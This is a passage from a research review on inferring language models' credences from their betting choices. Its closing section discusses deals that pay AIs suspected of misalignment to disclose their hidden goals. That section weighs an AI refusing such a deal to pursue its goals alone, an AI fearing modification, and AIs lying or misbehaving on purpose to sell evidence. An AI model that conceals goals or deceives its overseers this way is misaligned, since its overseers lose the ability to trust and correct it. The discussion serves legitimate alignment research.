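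| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Gamma at $10 | Gamma at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

These differences are large enough to matter for a correction. If an agent spends half its wealth on YES at 60 cents, we infer a credence of 0.76 using Sonnet 5's gamma from the smallest gamble, and 0.91 using its gamma from the largest.

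A single utility function could explain the two ends of GPT-5.6 Sol's range. An agent with a fixed gamma of 0.6 and some savings would ignore the risk in a 10-dollar gamble but care about it in a 10-million-dollar one. This can't explain the other three models, which were already cautious at 10 dollars. If Opus 5 were imagining someone with 1,000 dollars, giving up 50 cents of expected value to avoid the risk in the 10-dollar gamble would require a gamma of about 40. Something other than the declining value of each extra dollar must explain this caution, as in Rabin's example of people who refuse small favourable bets.

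Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a human habit, since people in experiments with real payoffs also become more cautious as stakes rise. The pattern could also come from training that rewards caution about serious consequences. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, also found that stakes matter. They tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were capable and consistent enough for their choices to be meaningful. One set of questions asked for advice for a user choosing between a sure payment and a chance of 10 dollars. Models often treated this as a maths problem and recommended the option with the higher average payoff. Clear differences between models appeared only with prizes of 1,000 dollars or more. When the choice was between a certain 30,000 dollars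 and a 1% chance of 10 million, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, whose average payoff is 100,000 dollars. Claude Opus 5 recommended the certain payment, on the grounds that the user would almost certainly regret gambling and couldn't repeat the bet enough times for the average to matter.

A model that treats small bets as arithmetic is convenient for an observer who wants its credences, because its break-even price should equal whatever probability it uses in the calculation, with no need for gamma. But the lotteries stated their probabilities, and for a bet on an election the model has to come up with its own.

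### Does an attitude carry over to another task?

The best evidence that it does comes from comparisons between models. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a drone past obstacles, assign priority to patients, and invest money. In each task, the model rated how risky the situation was and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to bold. Sun and colleagues estimated how bold each model was at a given level of perceived risk.

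Five of the six models kept the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Perfect agreement among five models is unlikely to be luck, although the analysis left out Grok 4 after its results were known.

Sun and colleagues also measured how sharply each model's choices changed as its perceived risk rose, and the order of the models on this measure differed from task to task. A correction needs this sensitivity as well as the ranking of models by boldness, because the ranking doesn't determine whether a model's gamma is 0.5 or 2.

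Their method has a further limitation for studying credences because it uses the model's own rating of the risk as its belief. If a model understates the danger but acts on its real belief, the method will record it as cautious. An observer can't use an attitude measured this way to check whether the model's stated probabilities are sincere, because the measurement is valid only if they are.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy gave each model the lotteries and a questionnaire about risky activities such as skydiving, then had it answer real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. The questionnaire predicted how risky a model's advice was, but the lotteries didn't. A parallel study of 547 people found the same pattern in how risky they preferred advice to be. The relationship with the questionnaire roughly held for five newer models. The researchers detected no effect of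 the user's appetite for risk on what the models recommended.

This finding helps with predicting a chatbot's advice but not with correcting its bets. Lotteries are much more like bets on an exchange than questions about skydiving are, but lottery results carried over only to other lotteries. Claude Opus 5 scored as fairly adventurous on the questionnaire but was cautious in the large lotteries, so a correction based on the questionnaire would adjust its bets too little.

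In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, the unit of payment affected how models treated risk. Claude Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral with tokens, whoever received them, but valued a gamble that averaged 10 dollars at 10% less than its average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral in almost every setting, including most of the realistic ones. It became strongly risk-averse when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions, as did Gemini 3.8 Flash.

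Newer models are generally more consistent than older ones. Adding a realistic setting shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of 21 conditions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in only one. Older models could already calculate the average payoff, but they more often chose against it because of the setting. Many models now base their choices directly on the numbers. If a deployed trading agent behaved this way, its small bets might be easy to correct, because its gamma would be close to zero.

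Claude Opus 5 is the main exception. Showing it all the offers together instead of one at a time moved its switching point by 1.5 tokens out of 10, while the same change made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. It refused 89% of the questions about its own autonomy when the gamble came first, but 1% when the safe option came first. An observer who mistook these refusals for decisions not to trade would infer bounds on the model's credence that are unrelated to its beliefs.

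Instructions and tone can override any measured attitude. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled after Tak and colleagues told it that it was afraid, and it gambled more after they told it that it was angry, even when the gamble paid less on average than the sure sum. Cook and colleagues had several models divide a sum between two players, and most offered close to half. When they described the same division as a currency trade, the offers fell towards zero. An agent that trades after reading alarming news may therefore have a different gamma than it had in a quiet test, although nobody has measured this on an exchange.

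Two other results from Tak and colleagues could affect methods that don't require gamma. The first is a gap between buying and selling prices. De Finetti's definition of probability assumes that an agent would buy or sell at the same price. Qwen3-4B would pay an average of 7.89 dollars for items such as a mug or a notebook, but would sell them for 5.17. People usually ask for more than they would pay. If the model priced contracts in the same way, an observer would infer a higher credence from its buying price than from its selling price.

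The second result comes from a test in which Tak and colleagues asked models to bet on drawing a red ball, either from an urn that was half red or from one with an unknown mixture. Most of the models almost always chose the half-red urn, a much stronger preference for known chances than people usually show. As the previous section explained, a dislike of unknown chances undermines methods that rely on known ones. A model with a dislike this strong might prefer a lottery with a 60% chance of winning to a bet on an event it considers 80% likely, and the observer would record its credence as less than 0.60.

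## Do language models bet in line with the probabilities they state?

A language model can state a probability in one session and bet on the same event in another. If the stated probability is its credence, its bets should be consistent with it. A model that states 80% should buy YES at 70 cents, and if told to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should stake a third of its money. Researchers have tested this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they assume about the model's preferences.

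### Bets with an instructed utility function

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models an imaginary 100 dollars and asked them to trade as if they had either linear or logarithmic utility.

As a warm-up, the models bet on a fair coin. If a market puts the chance of heads at 25%, a trader with 100 dollars should stake all of it on heads under linear utility and 33 dollars under logarithmic utility. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every bet right. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small were right with linear utility but off by 8 to 21 dollars with logarithmic utility. Only Gemma 2, a small open model, bet on the wrong side.

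The main test used 366 forecasting questions from Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. In one session, the researchers obtained each model's probability, either by asking for a number or by asking "true or false" and comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. In another session, they presented the Metaculus forecast as a market price and asked for a bet.

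The bets often contradicted the forecasts. Each model took the side its own forecast favoured at most 79% of the time in every version of the test, and the GPT models took the other side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to the stakes their forecasts implied if they had bet nothing.

Such a mismatch can greatly change an inferred credence. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027, and YES cost 45.4 cents. If a model states a probability of 0.60 but stakes 20 dollars on NO, the bet implies a credence of 0.36 when read as a Kelly stake.

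Risk aversion can't explain bets on the wrong side, because an agent that wants money and has no prior stake should choose the side it thinks is underpriced, however cautious it is. Deference to the market can't explain them either. The models saw the price only when they bet, so they might reasonably have moved their estimates towards it. But an estimate that moves part of the way to the price is still on the same side of it, so the model should bet less but in the same direction.

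The direction of a model's bets correlated at about 90% between the two utility functions, so something fairly stable guided the bets, even if it wasn't the stated probability. It could have been a second estimate, because the betting prompt told the model to form its own view before choosing. If the first estimate was close to the price, a second one that differed by a few points would be enough to reverse the bet.

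It could also have been a repeated mistake, such as betting on the outcome the model rated more likely instead of the one priced below the model's forecast. With a forecast of 0.30 for YES and a YES price of 20 cents, a model making this mistake would buy NO when it should buy YES. The warm-up couldn't reveal this mistake because it used a fair coin, whose sides are equally likely. Some models may also have copied the only worked example in the sample prompt for the Metaculus questions, in which the trader bet on YES.

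Pal and colleagues ran two other tests that don't involve money. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. Most models did so only moderately, and Mistral Small's stated probabilities had almost no relation to its use of the tool. In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should back down more often on answers it is less sure of. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. GPT-4o was among the best models at standing by its confident answers but usually bet against its forecasts, so a model can evidently be consistent in one kind of decision and not in another.

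Better-calibrated models acted only slightly more consistently. Across all the tests, the correlation between a model's calibration and its consistency averaged 0.17, though seven models are too few to estimate this precisely. All seven are from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 or earlier, and newer models have done much better in similar tests.

### Stakes as a signal of confidence

Even if a model's stakes don't match its stated probabilities, they may still show which bets it is surest of. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Each predictor started with a million imaginary coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on every prediction, at even odds. Over 5,400 bets, larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

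| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Part of this pattern may come from changes between rounds rather than from confidence in individual predictions. The models bet in four rounds and learned the results after each one. Their average bankroll grew from 1 million coins at the start to 4.3 million before the last round, which allowed larger stakes. Accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Larger bets could therefore be more accurate overall even if every stake within a round were the same size. But this can't account for the 99% accuracy of the largest bets, which is well above the average for even the last round.

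The stakes rank the predictions by confidence but don't give a credence for each. At even odds, the Kelly stake for a single bet is twice the credence minus one, so a credence of 0.90 calls for 80% of the bankroll. The limit of 100,000 coins prevented a stake that large, and each round's bankroll had to cover 150 bets. Todasco also didn't ask for probabilities, so there were none to compare with the stakes.

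### Two tests that assume no utility function

Instructions may not be enough to determine a model's utility function. Yamin and colleagues, whose medical experiment the first section described, devised two tests of stated probabilities that don't require knowing that function. Utility can depend in any way on the action and the outcome, and the model's choices can be partly random.

The first test, called sufficiency, checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. If it does, then among cases with the same stated probability, the model's action should tell an observer nothing more about the outcome:

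P(outcome | stated probability, action) = P(outcome | stated probability).

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses illness in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill but only 10 of the others are, the model's diagnoses use information that its stated probabilities don't reflect. An agent whose credence was really 30% for every patient would have no basis for separating the two groups so well.

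The second test, monotonicity, checks whether choices move with the stated probability. With two options, such as buying YES or doing nothing, the chance of buying should never fall as the stated probability rises. With three or more options, there must be some way of valuing them under which, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards those that are better if the event happens.

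A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model that states random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions contain no information, but its choices don't move with its stated probabilities. A model that passes both tests behaves the same as some nearly rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities. That doesn't prove the model has those credences, because a model that deliberately states false probabilities could pass by acting on them too.

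The experiment covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout could each diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the sufficiency test. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the others.

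A model can fail sufficiency by a small margin without hiding anything, for example if it rounds both 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.30 when stating them but acts on the unrounded figures. The models did better on monotonicity. Choices clearly moved with stated probabilities in nine combinations, and in six more the results were compatible with no movement over part of the range. Only Llama on childhood fever clearly failed.

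### Why varying delays would break the sufficiency test

The sufficiency test assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, any pattern of choices would fit some utility function that favoured whichever action was chosen in each case, so no pattern could fail the test.

Contracts with different settlement dates violate the assumption. Suppose the example agent states a probability of 0.80 for each of 200 events, and a YES contract on each costs 75 cents. Half the contracts settle at once and half in a year. With a discount factor of 0.909, the agent will pay at most 80 cents for an immediate contract and 72.7 cents for a later one, so it buys the 100 immediate contracts and none of the later ones.

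If 85 of the immediate events happen but only 75 of the later ones, the agent's purchases help to predict the outcomes, so it fails the test. It fails even though it stated its credence sincerely and acted on it every time. Its forecasts were slightly too low for the immediate events and slightly too high for the later ones, and its impatience led it to buy differently in the two groups. If 80% of each group had happened, it would have passed.

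Prices that vary from case to case cause the same problem, and probably a worse one, because a market price also gives information about the outcome. An agent that states 0.60 for two events will buy YES at 50 cents and refuse it at 70, and the event priced at 70 may well be the more likely one. The sufficiency test therefore can't be applied directly to the Metaculus bets. To use the test on bets, an evaluator should offer every contract at the same price with the same settlement date, or run the test separately for each combination of price and date.

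### Inferring what the model wants from its choices

In a second paper on the same medical tasks, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) took the stated probabilities as credences and looked for the preferences that best explained the decisions. They estimated how much weight each model seemed to give to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

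The estimated costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers instead used the costs the models reported, the match fell to between 24% and 58%. A model's own account of its preferences is therefore a poor basis for correcting its bets.

When the prompt specified the costs, the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of settings with minimal reasoning and an eighth with high reasoning. An observer who computes a credence from the size of an instructed bet should allow for these errors. Which side the model bets on is safer evidence, because it doesn't depend on how cautious the model is.

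Putting a probability in the prompt had a stronger effect. When the models saw the probability they had stated in an earlier session, the share of their decisions that fitted it rose to between 85% and 100%. The estimated costs also changed, and the models deferred less. So showing a model its own forecast makes it look more consistent partly by changing how it decides. An evaluator who wants to know whether a stated probability explains a model's ordinary bets should keep that probability out of the session in which the model bets.

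### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

In all these comparisons, researchers treat one stated number as the model's belief and check whether the model's actions fit it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treated every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief. If a model has such a belief, a single number for each case should predict all its answers about that case.

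The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model gave 16 answers in separate sessions. Three were about probability: a number, a range and a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

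Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One version told the model to act if the probability was at least some threshold, another gave the relative costs of the two possible errors, and the third offered a bet:

| Threshold | Cost of missing a true case, compared with a false alarm | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | Win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | Win 4 points or lose 1 |
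| 10% | 9 times | Win 9 points or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | Win 19 points or lose 1 |

The three versions in each row are the same decision for an agent that cares only about its average payoff. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is like buying YES at 20 cents, and both are worth taking at any credence above 0.20.

The statistical model gives each case a hidden belief z and assumes that

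log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

where a and b can differ between prompts but b must be positive, so that a higher belief always makes the action more likely. The stated probability sets the scale of z. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equal −a / b, and the corresponding value of z is the threshold it actually uses, which may differ from the one in the prompt.

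Smolin and Wilder inferred z, the hidden number for each case, from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the equations to two of the three prompt versions and predicted the third, or to two subject areas and predicted the other. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't help. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

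A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. For the best models, it accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance. Stated probabilities did far better here than in the Metaculus bets, probably in part because the models are newer. The tasks also differ, since here the evidence was in the prompt and there was no market price to weigh against the model's own estimate.

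### Risk aversion or misreading?

The matched prompts also showed that weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the paper examines in detail.

An observer who relied only on the bet's odds would underestimate a weaker model's credence. If the model took the 4-to-1 bet only at credences above 0.36, it would refuse at 0.35, and the observer would conclude that its credence was at most 0.20.

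Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make such behaviour rational, but take no position on whether it does. The pattern across the four bets could help answer that question. The table shows the lowest credence at which four kinds of agent would accept each bet. The first cares only about its average payoff. The second is loss-averse and weighs a lost point 2.25 times as heavily as a gained one. The third has logarithmic utility and a wealth of 10 points. The fourth ignores the odds and bets only on outcomes it thinks are more likely than not.

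| Bet | Average payoff only | Loss-averse | Logarithmic utility | Ignores the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 2 or lose 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Win 4 or lose 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Win 9 or lose 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Win 19 or lose 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Loss aversion would also explain why the bets stand out. Only the bets require the agent to weigh a loss against a gain. In the version about errors, both bad results are losses, so an agent that gives losses extra weight does so for both, and their relative weight stays the same.

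Other evidence points towards misreading. Less capable models strayed further from instructed thresholds in general. A prompt that tells the model to act above a probability of 20% involves no payoff, so failing to follow it isn't risk aversion. The gap on bets also shrank as models became more capable. They may have made fewer arithmetic mistakes, but risk may also have influenced them less, since newer models tend to treat small gambles as arithmetic.

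A third possibility is that some models object to the bet itself. The prompt asked whether the model would recommend accepting a bet that pays if a patient has kidney disease. A model might decline because it treats gambling on someone's health as wrong, but still recommend a screening test for the same patient.

Offering the opposite bet would distinguish between some of these explanations. A model that is averse to risk or to gambling should take either bet only at better odds. A model that lowers its estimate of the disease's probability when offered a bet should need better odds to bet on the disease but accept worse odds to bet against it.

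### Probabilities that shift when payoffs appear

Betting theory assumes that an agent's credence in an event doesn't depend on what the agent stands to win or lose. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone and averaged the answers. Then, in a new session, they added two options and their costs, and asked for both a probability and a choice.

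In one case, the model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so support was worthwhile if the chance of dropping out was at least 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. The costs aren't evidence of whether the student will drop out, so they shouldn't affect the probability the model states.

When the models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities changed by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between answers. Between a quarter and a half of each model's choices also contradicted the probability in the same response, and larger models did little better. Reasoning first reduced this share to between 5% and 8% for the three best models.

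If a model's choice doesn't follow from its probability, its bet is weak evidence of any credence. If instead the probability itself moves with the payoffs, the bet may accurately reveal a credence, but only the one the model has while facing that bet. Two bets on the same event at different stakes could then reveal two credences. An observer using the method from the section on risk aversion, which compares an agent's stakes at two prices, would wrongly attribute the difference to the agent's gamma.

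The models also often failed to notice when a decision had no right answer because a cost was missing. In some prompts, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Without reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, 11% to 43% of the time. Inferring a model's credence from its bet assumes that the model took in the bet's terms.

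Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to be consistent. Each training example paired a model's own probability, based on the evidence alone, with the choice that followed from it under the stated costs. The training included no information about how often the events really happened.

Training without written reasoning reduced the shift in probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12. It also reduced contradictory choices in every model, including in subject areas left out of the training. The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the payoffs. When the researchers left a type of description out of training, such as both betting and trading, 16% to 43% of choices using that type still contradicted the stated probability. Training with written reasoning brought contradictions below 2% for the three best models, but only for familiar descriptions. With unfamiliar types, three of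 the six models did worse than when they reasoned without training.

This kind of training is useful to an observer who infers credences from bets, but it makes consistency between a model's bets and its stated probabilities weaker evidence that those probabilities are its actual credences. A developer could use the same method to train a model to act on any number it states, true or false. Consistency would then show that the training worked, and the observer would need other evidence that the model was stating its actual credences.

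### Probabilities that contradict one another

A model can also state probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar, whose Dutch books against fifteen models appeared in the first section, measured this inconsistency by the profit an opponent could guarantee for each dollar staked. That profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities consistent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. In the first section's example, a model's probabilities for two ranges of return added up to 0.0334 less than its probability for the two combined. Raising the first two by about 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount would make them consistent.

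This gives a rough limit on how precisely an observer could infer a credence from one answer. The average adjustment was a negligible 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. An observer who asked Mistral Small 3.2 about an event directly, and then calculated the same probability from its answers about related events, could get two very different results and would have no reason to call either one the model's credence.

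The inconsistency comes more from the wording of the prompt than from randomness, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time. Adding a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning made its probabilities less consistent, and a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" increased the inconsistency about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency, but someone who watches the model bet on one contract at a time will see the less consistent probabilities.

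Even if a model's stated probabilities are consistent, they might not guide its bets. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends a test by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that uses only choices. The agent divides a budget between contracts at various prices, and the test checks whether a single set of credences and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function could explain all its choices.

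Suppose an agent splits its money between YES and NO shares, whose prices add up to the dollar that a winning share pays. A risk-averse agent will buy more YES shares than NO shares only if its credence in the event is at least the YES price. If it does so when YES costs 60 cents, its credence must be at least 0.60. If it buys more NO shares than YES shares when YES costs 50 cents, its credence must be at most 0.50. No single credence fits both choices, however risk-averse the agent is.

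Andrews found no published use of this test on language models. The test wouldn't rely on stated probabilities or instructed utilities, but passing it would show only that the agent's credences are consistent, not that they are sensible. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. A version exists without that assumption, but an observer using it can't separate the agent's credence from the value it places on money, as the section on prior stakes showed.

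### Do language models have credences?

Whether these results show that models have credences depends partly on what a credence is. Smolin and Wilder discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The most capable models in their study come close to this standard, since one number per case predicted many kinds of answer, including kinds not used to fit the equations.

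Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone who thinks belief requires more than predictable behaviour can accept all of this and still deny that models believe anything. That dispute matters less for interpreting bets. To infer a probability from a bet, an observer needs only a number that guides the model's choices across different payoffs, as a credence would.

A more practical objection is that a model may not have a credence until someone asks for it. The study prompted the models to reason before answering, so a model may have worked out a new probability each time. People often do this too, and an estimate made on the spot can still guide a choice. But the credence then depends on the reasoning that produced it, and the evidence suggests that this dependence is strong.

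The Metaculus results are harder to reconcile with stable credences. Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods for obtaining a model's confidence may miss the belief it acts on, or that the model may have no fixed belief. They think both explanations are partly right. The high agreement between bets under different utility functions supports the first, while the shifting probabilities of small models support the second. The case that the strongest recent models have credences is fairly good for tasks where the prompt contains the evidence and payoffs. Nobody has run an equally thorough test on an agent that gathers its own evidence and trades over weeks.

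A credence could belong to the model, meaning one set of weights, or to a single session with its own text. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times without giving a number, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

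A credence therefore seems to depend on both the model and the session. If an observer asks one copy of a model for a probability and watches another copy bet, the stated probability may not match the bet, even though each copy would have bet in line with its own answer. To rule this out, the observer can save the session just before the bet and run two copies from that point, asking one for the probability and letting the other bet.

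## What do choices about promised payments reveal about an AI's beliefs?

An AI can also face a bet in which people have promised one of the payoffs. Suppose a developer suspects that an AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals the developer didn't intend. The developer offers it a modest reward for cooperating, for example by disclosing those goals. The AI can accept, or it can refuse and hope to gain more by pursuing the goals on its own. If it refuses, it might be confident of succeeding, or it might not expect the developer to pay.

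### One choice, two credences

Suppose the reward is 40 dollars, and an AI with no other money can refuse it for some chance of gaining 100 dollars and otherwise nothing. If the AI values every dollar equally and is sure that the developer will pay at once, it refuses only if its credence that it would gain the 100 dollars is above 0.40. If instead its utility is the square root of the money it holds, it refuses only if that credence is above √40 / √100, or about 0.63.

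Now suppose the risk-neutral AI thinks there is only a 70% chance that the developer will keep the promise. The promise is then worth 28 dollars on average, and a refusal shows only that the AI's credence in success is above 0.28. In general, the AI refuses if

credence in success × u(100) > trust × u(40),

where trust is its credence that the developer will pay if it accepts, and u is its utility function, with u(0) set to zero. Even an observer who knows the utility function learns only about the ratio of the two credences. A risk-neutral AI would refuse if it had complete trust and a credence in success of 0.90, but also if it had a trust of 0.10 and a credence in success of 0.05.

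Distrust makes an AI more likely to refuse a promised payment and risk aversion makes it more likely to accept, so the two can cancel out. An AI with square-root utility and a trust of 0.63 refuses when its credence in success is above 0.40, just as a risk-neutral AI with complete trust would. An observer who ignored both effects would therefore draw the right conclusion about this AI's credence, but only by luck.

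Accepting a promised payment can reveal how much an AI trusts the promise. If the observer already knows that a risk-neutral AI puts its chance of success at 20%, and the AI accepts the 40 dollars, its trust must be at least 0.50.

The AI may also suspect that the whole situation is a test and that neither the reward nor the 100 dollars exists. If the test has no other consequences, this suspicion lowers both credences by the same factor, so it doesn't change the choice, unlike a suspicion that only the promise is fake.

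Delay can lower the value of a promise twice. With a return of 10% a year available elsewhere, a dollar due in five years is worth 62 cents today, and the AI may also doubt that the promise will last that long. If it thinks the offer has a 90% chance of being genuine, and that each year brings a 5% chance that the developer becomes unable or unwilling to pay, its trust is 0.90 × 0.95^5, or 0.70. The table shows the credence in success above which the AI refuses, assuming that the 100 dollars would arrive at once:

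| Promise | Risk-neutral AI | AI with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trust, immediate payment | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Trust of 0.70, immediate payment | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Trust of 0.70, payment in five years | 0.17 | 0.35 |

If the 100 dollars also took five years to arrive, the discount would apply to both sides and the last row would be the same as the second.

### Trust in the promise

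AIs have good reasons to doubt promised payments. Developers often test them in invented situations. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) add in *Risk-Averse AIs* that developers control nearly all the information an AI sees, including any evidence that they keep their promises. If a payment is due far in the future, society might change so much by then that nobody honours it. A researcher may also sincerely promise something that only the company or a government could deliver.

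Accepting may also have a downside for the AI. Peter Salib, a law professor, told Transformer that an AI that reveals its misalignment invites its developers to modify it or hold it back from deployment. If a risk-neutral AI minded this as much as losing 15 dollars, an immediate promise that it trusted at 0.70 would be worth only 13 dollars to it. It would then refuse the promise if its credence in success were above 0.13.

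To learn how confident the AI is of succeeding, an observer therefore needs a separate measure of its trust. One method is to ask the AI for the smallest immediate payment it would accept instead of the promise. A risk-neutral AI with a trust of 0.70 would accept anything above 28 dollars, which directly gives the threshold of 0.28. The answer also includes any discount for delay. An AI with square-root utility would accept as little as 19.60 dollars, and the observer would still need to know its utility function to calculate the threshold of 0.44.

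Another method is to change how believable the promise is. In a proposal described in Transformer, Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton suggest that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs they deceive in safety tests. If an AI trusted the tag and still refused an offer, distrust would be a less likely explanation.

The developer also has to trust the AI. If nobody can check whether the AI has cooperated, it can take the 40 dollars and still try for the 100. It would then accept the offer regardless of its chance of success, so the developer could not infer that chance from its acceptance. Offers for disclosure are less open to this problem because the developer can often check the evidence before paying, whereas a promise to behave well in future is much harder to check.

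### Offers of real money

In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of 100 real dollars for reporting their own misalignment. More important and convincing evidence would earn a larger share, and each model could say how it wanted the researchers to spend its money. To build trust, the prompt linked to a public record of payments. The researchers ran the test five times with each model.

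Only two models claimed the reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in one. Most of what they reported was minor, such as making things up or producing biased content when prompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro also described its own wish for the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. Finlinson and West donated Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation the model had named in three of its reports. At Gemini 2.0 Flash's request, they tested it for bias and found a moderate tendency towards stereotypes.

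*Xodarap's Shortform* reports two later rounds of the programme. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model to claim a reward. In December, ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all declined in every run.

An observer can infer almost nothing from these refusals about how confident the models were that they would gain something by refusing. The models generally said that they weren't misaligned, and an AI that believes it has nothing to disclose may refuse no matter how much it trusts the offer. The offer also had no equivalent of the 100 dollars, so the observer can't calculate a threshold.

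The payment may not have affected the answers. In trial runs, Finlinson and West told the models they wouldn't be paid, and the models seemed to behave much as they did when the reward was real. But the comparison isn't clean, because the same message asked the models to act as they would in a real situation.

The acceptances are also hard to interpret, because a reward for convincing evidence of misalignment gives even a well-behaved model a reason to exaggerate. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed this out when it declined. Transformer also raises the possibility that an AI could misbehave on purpose and then sell the evidence.

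Transformer also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. Some offers included a donation to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to take the model's objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

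If Claude had wanted the money and believed the promise, the donation should have made the offer more attractive. Perhaps it cared little about the money, doubted that the researchers would pay, or was already so willing to object that money made little difference. The formula multiplies trust by the value of the payment, so this result doesn't show which of the two was low.

A more informative experiment would use models with something to disclose and vary how believable the promise is. Manifund's funding proposal *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models* describes such a test. Researchers would offer models with known misbehaviour deals such as a 100-dollar donation for each problem they disclose, and compare ways of making the offer credible.

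### A proposal to make AIs risk-averse

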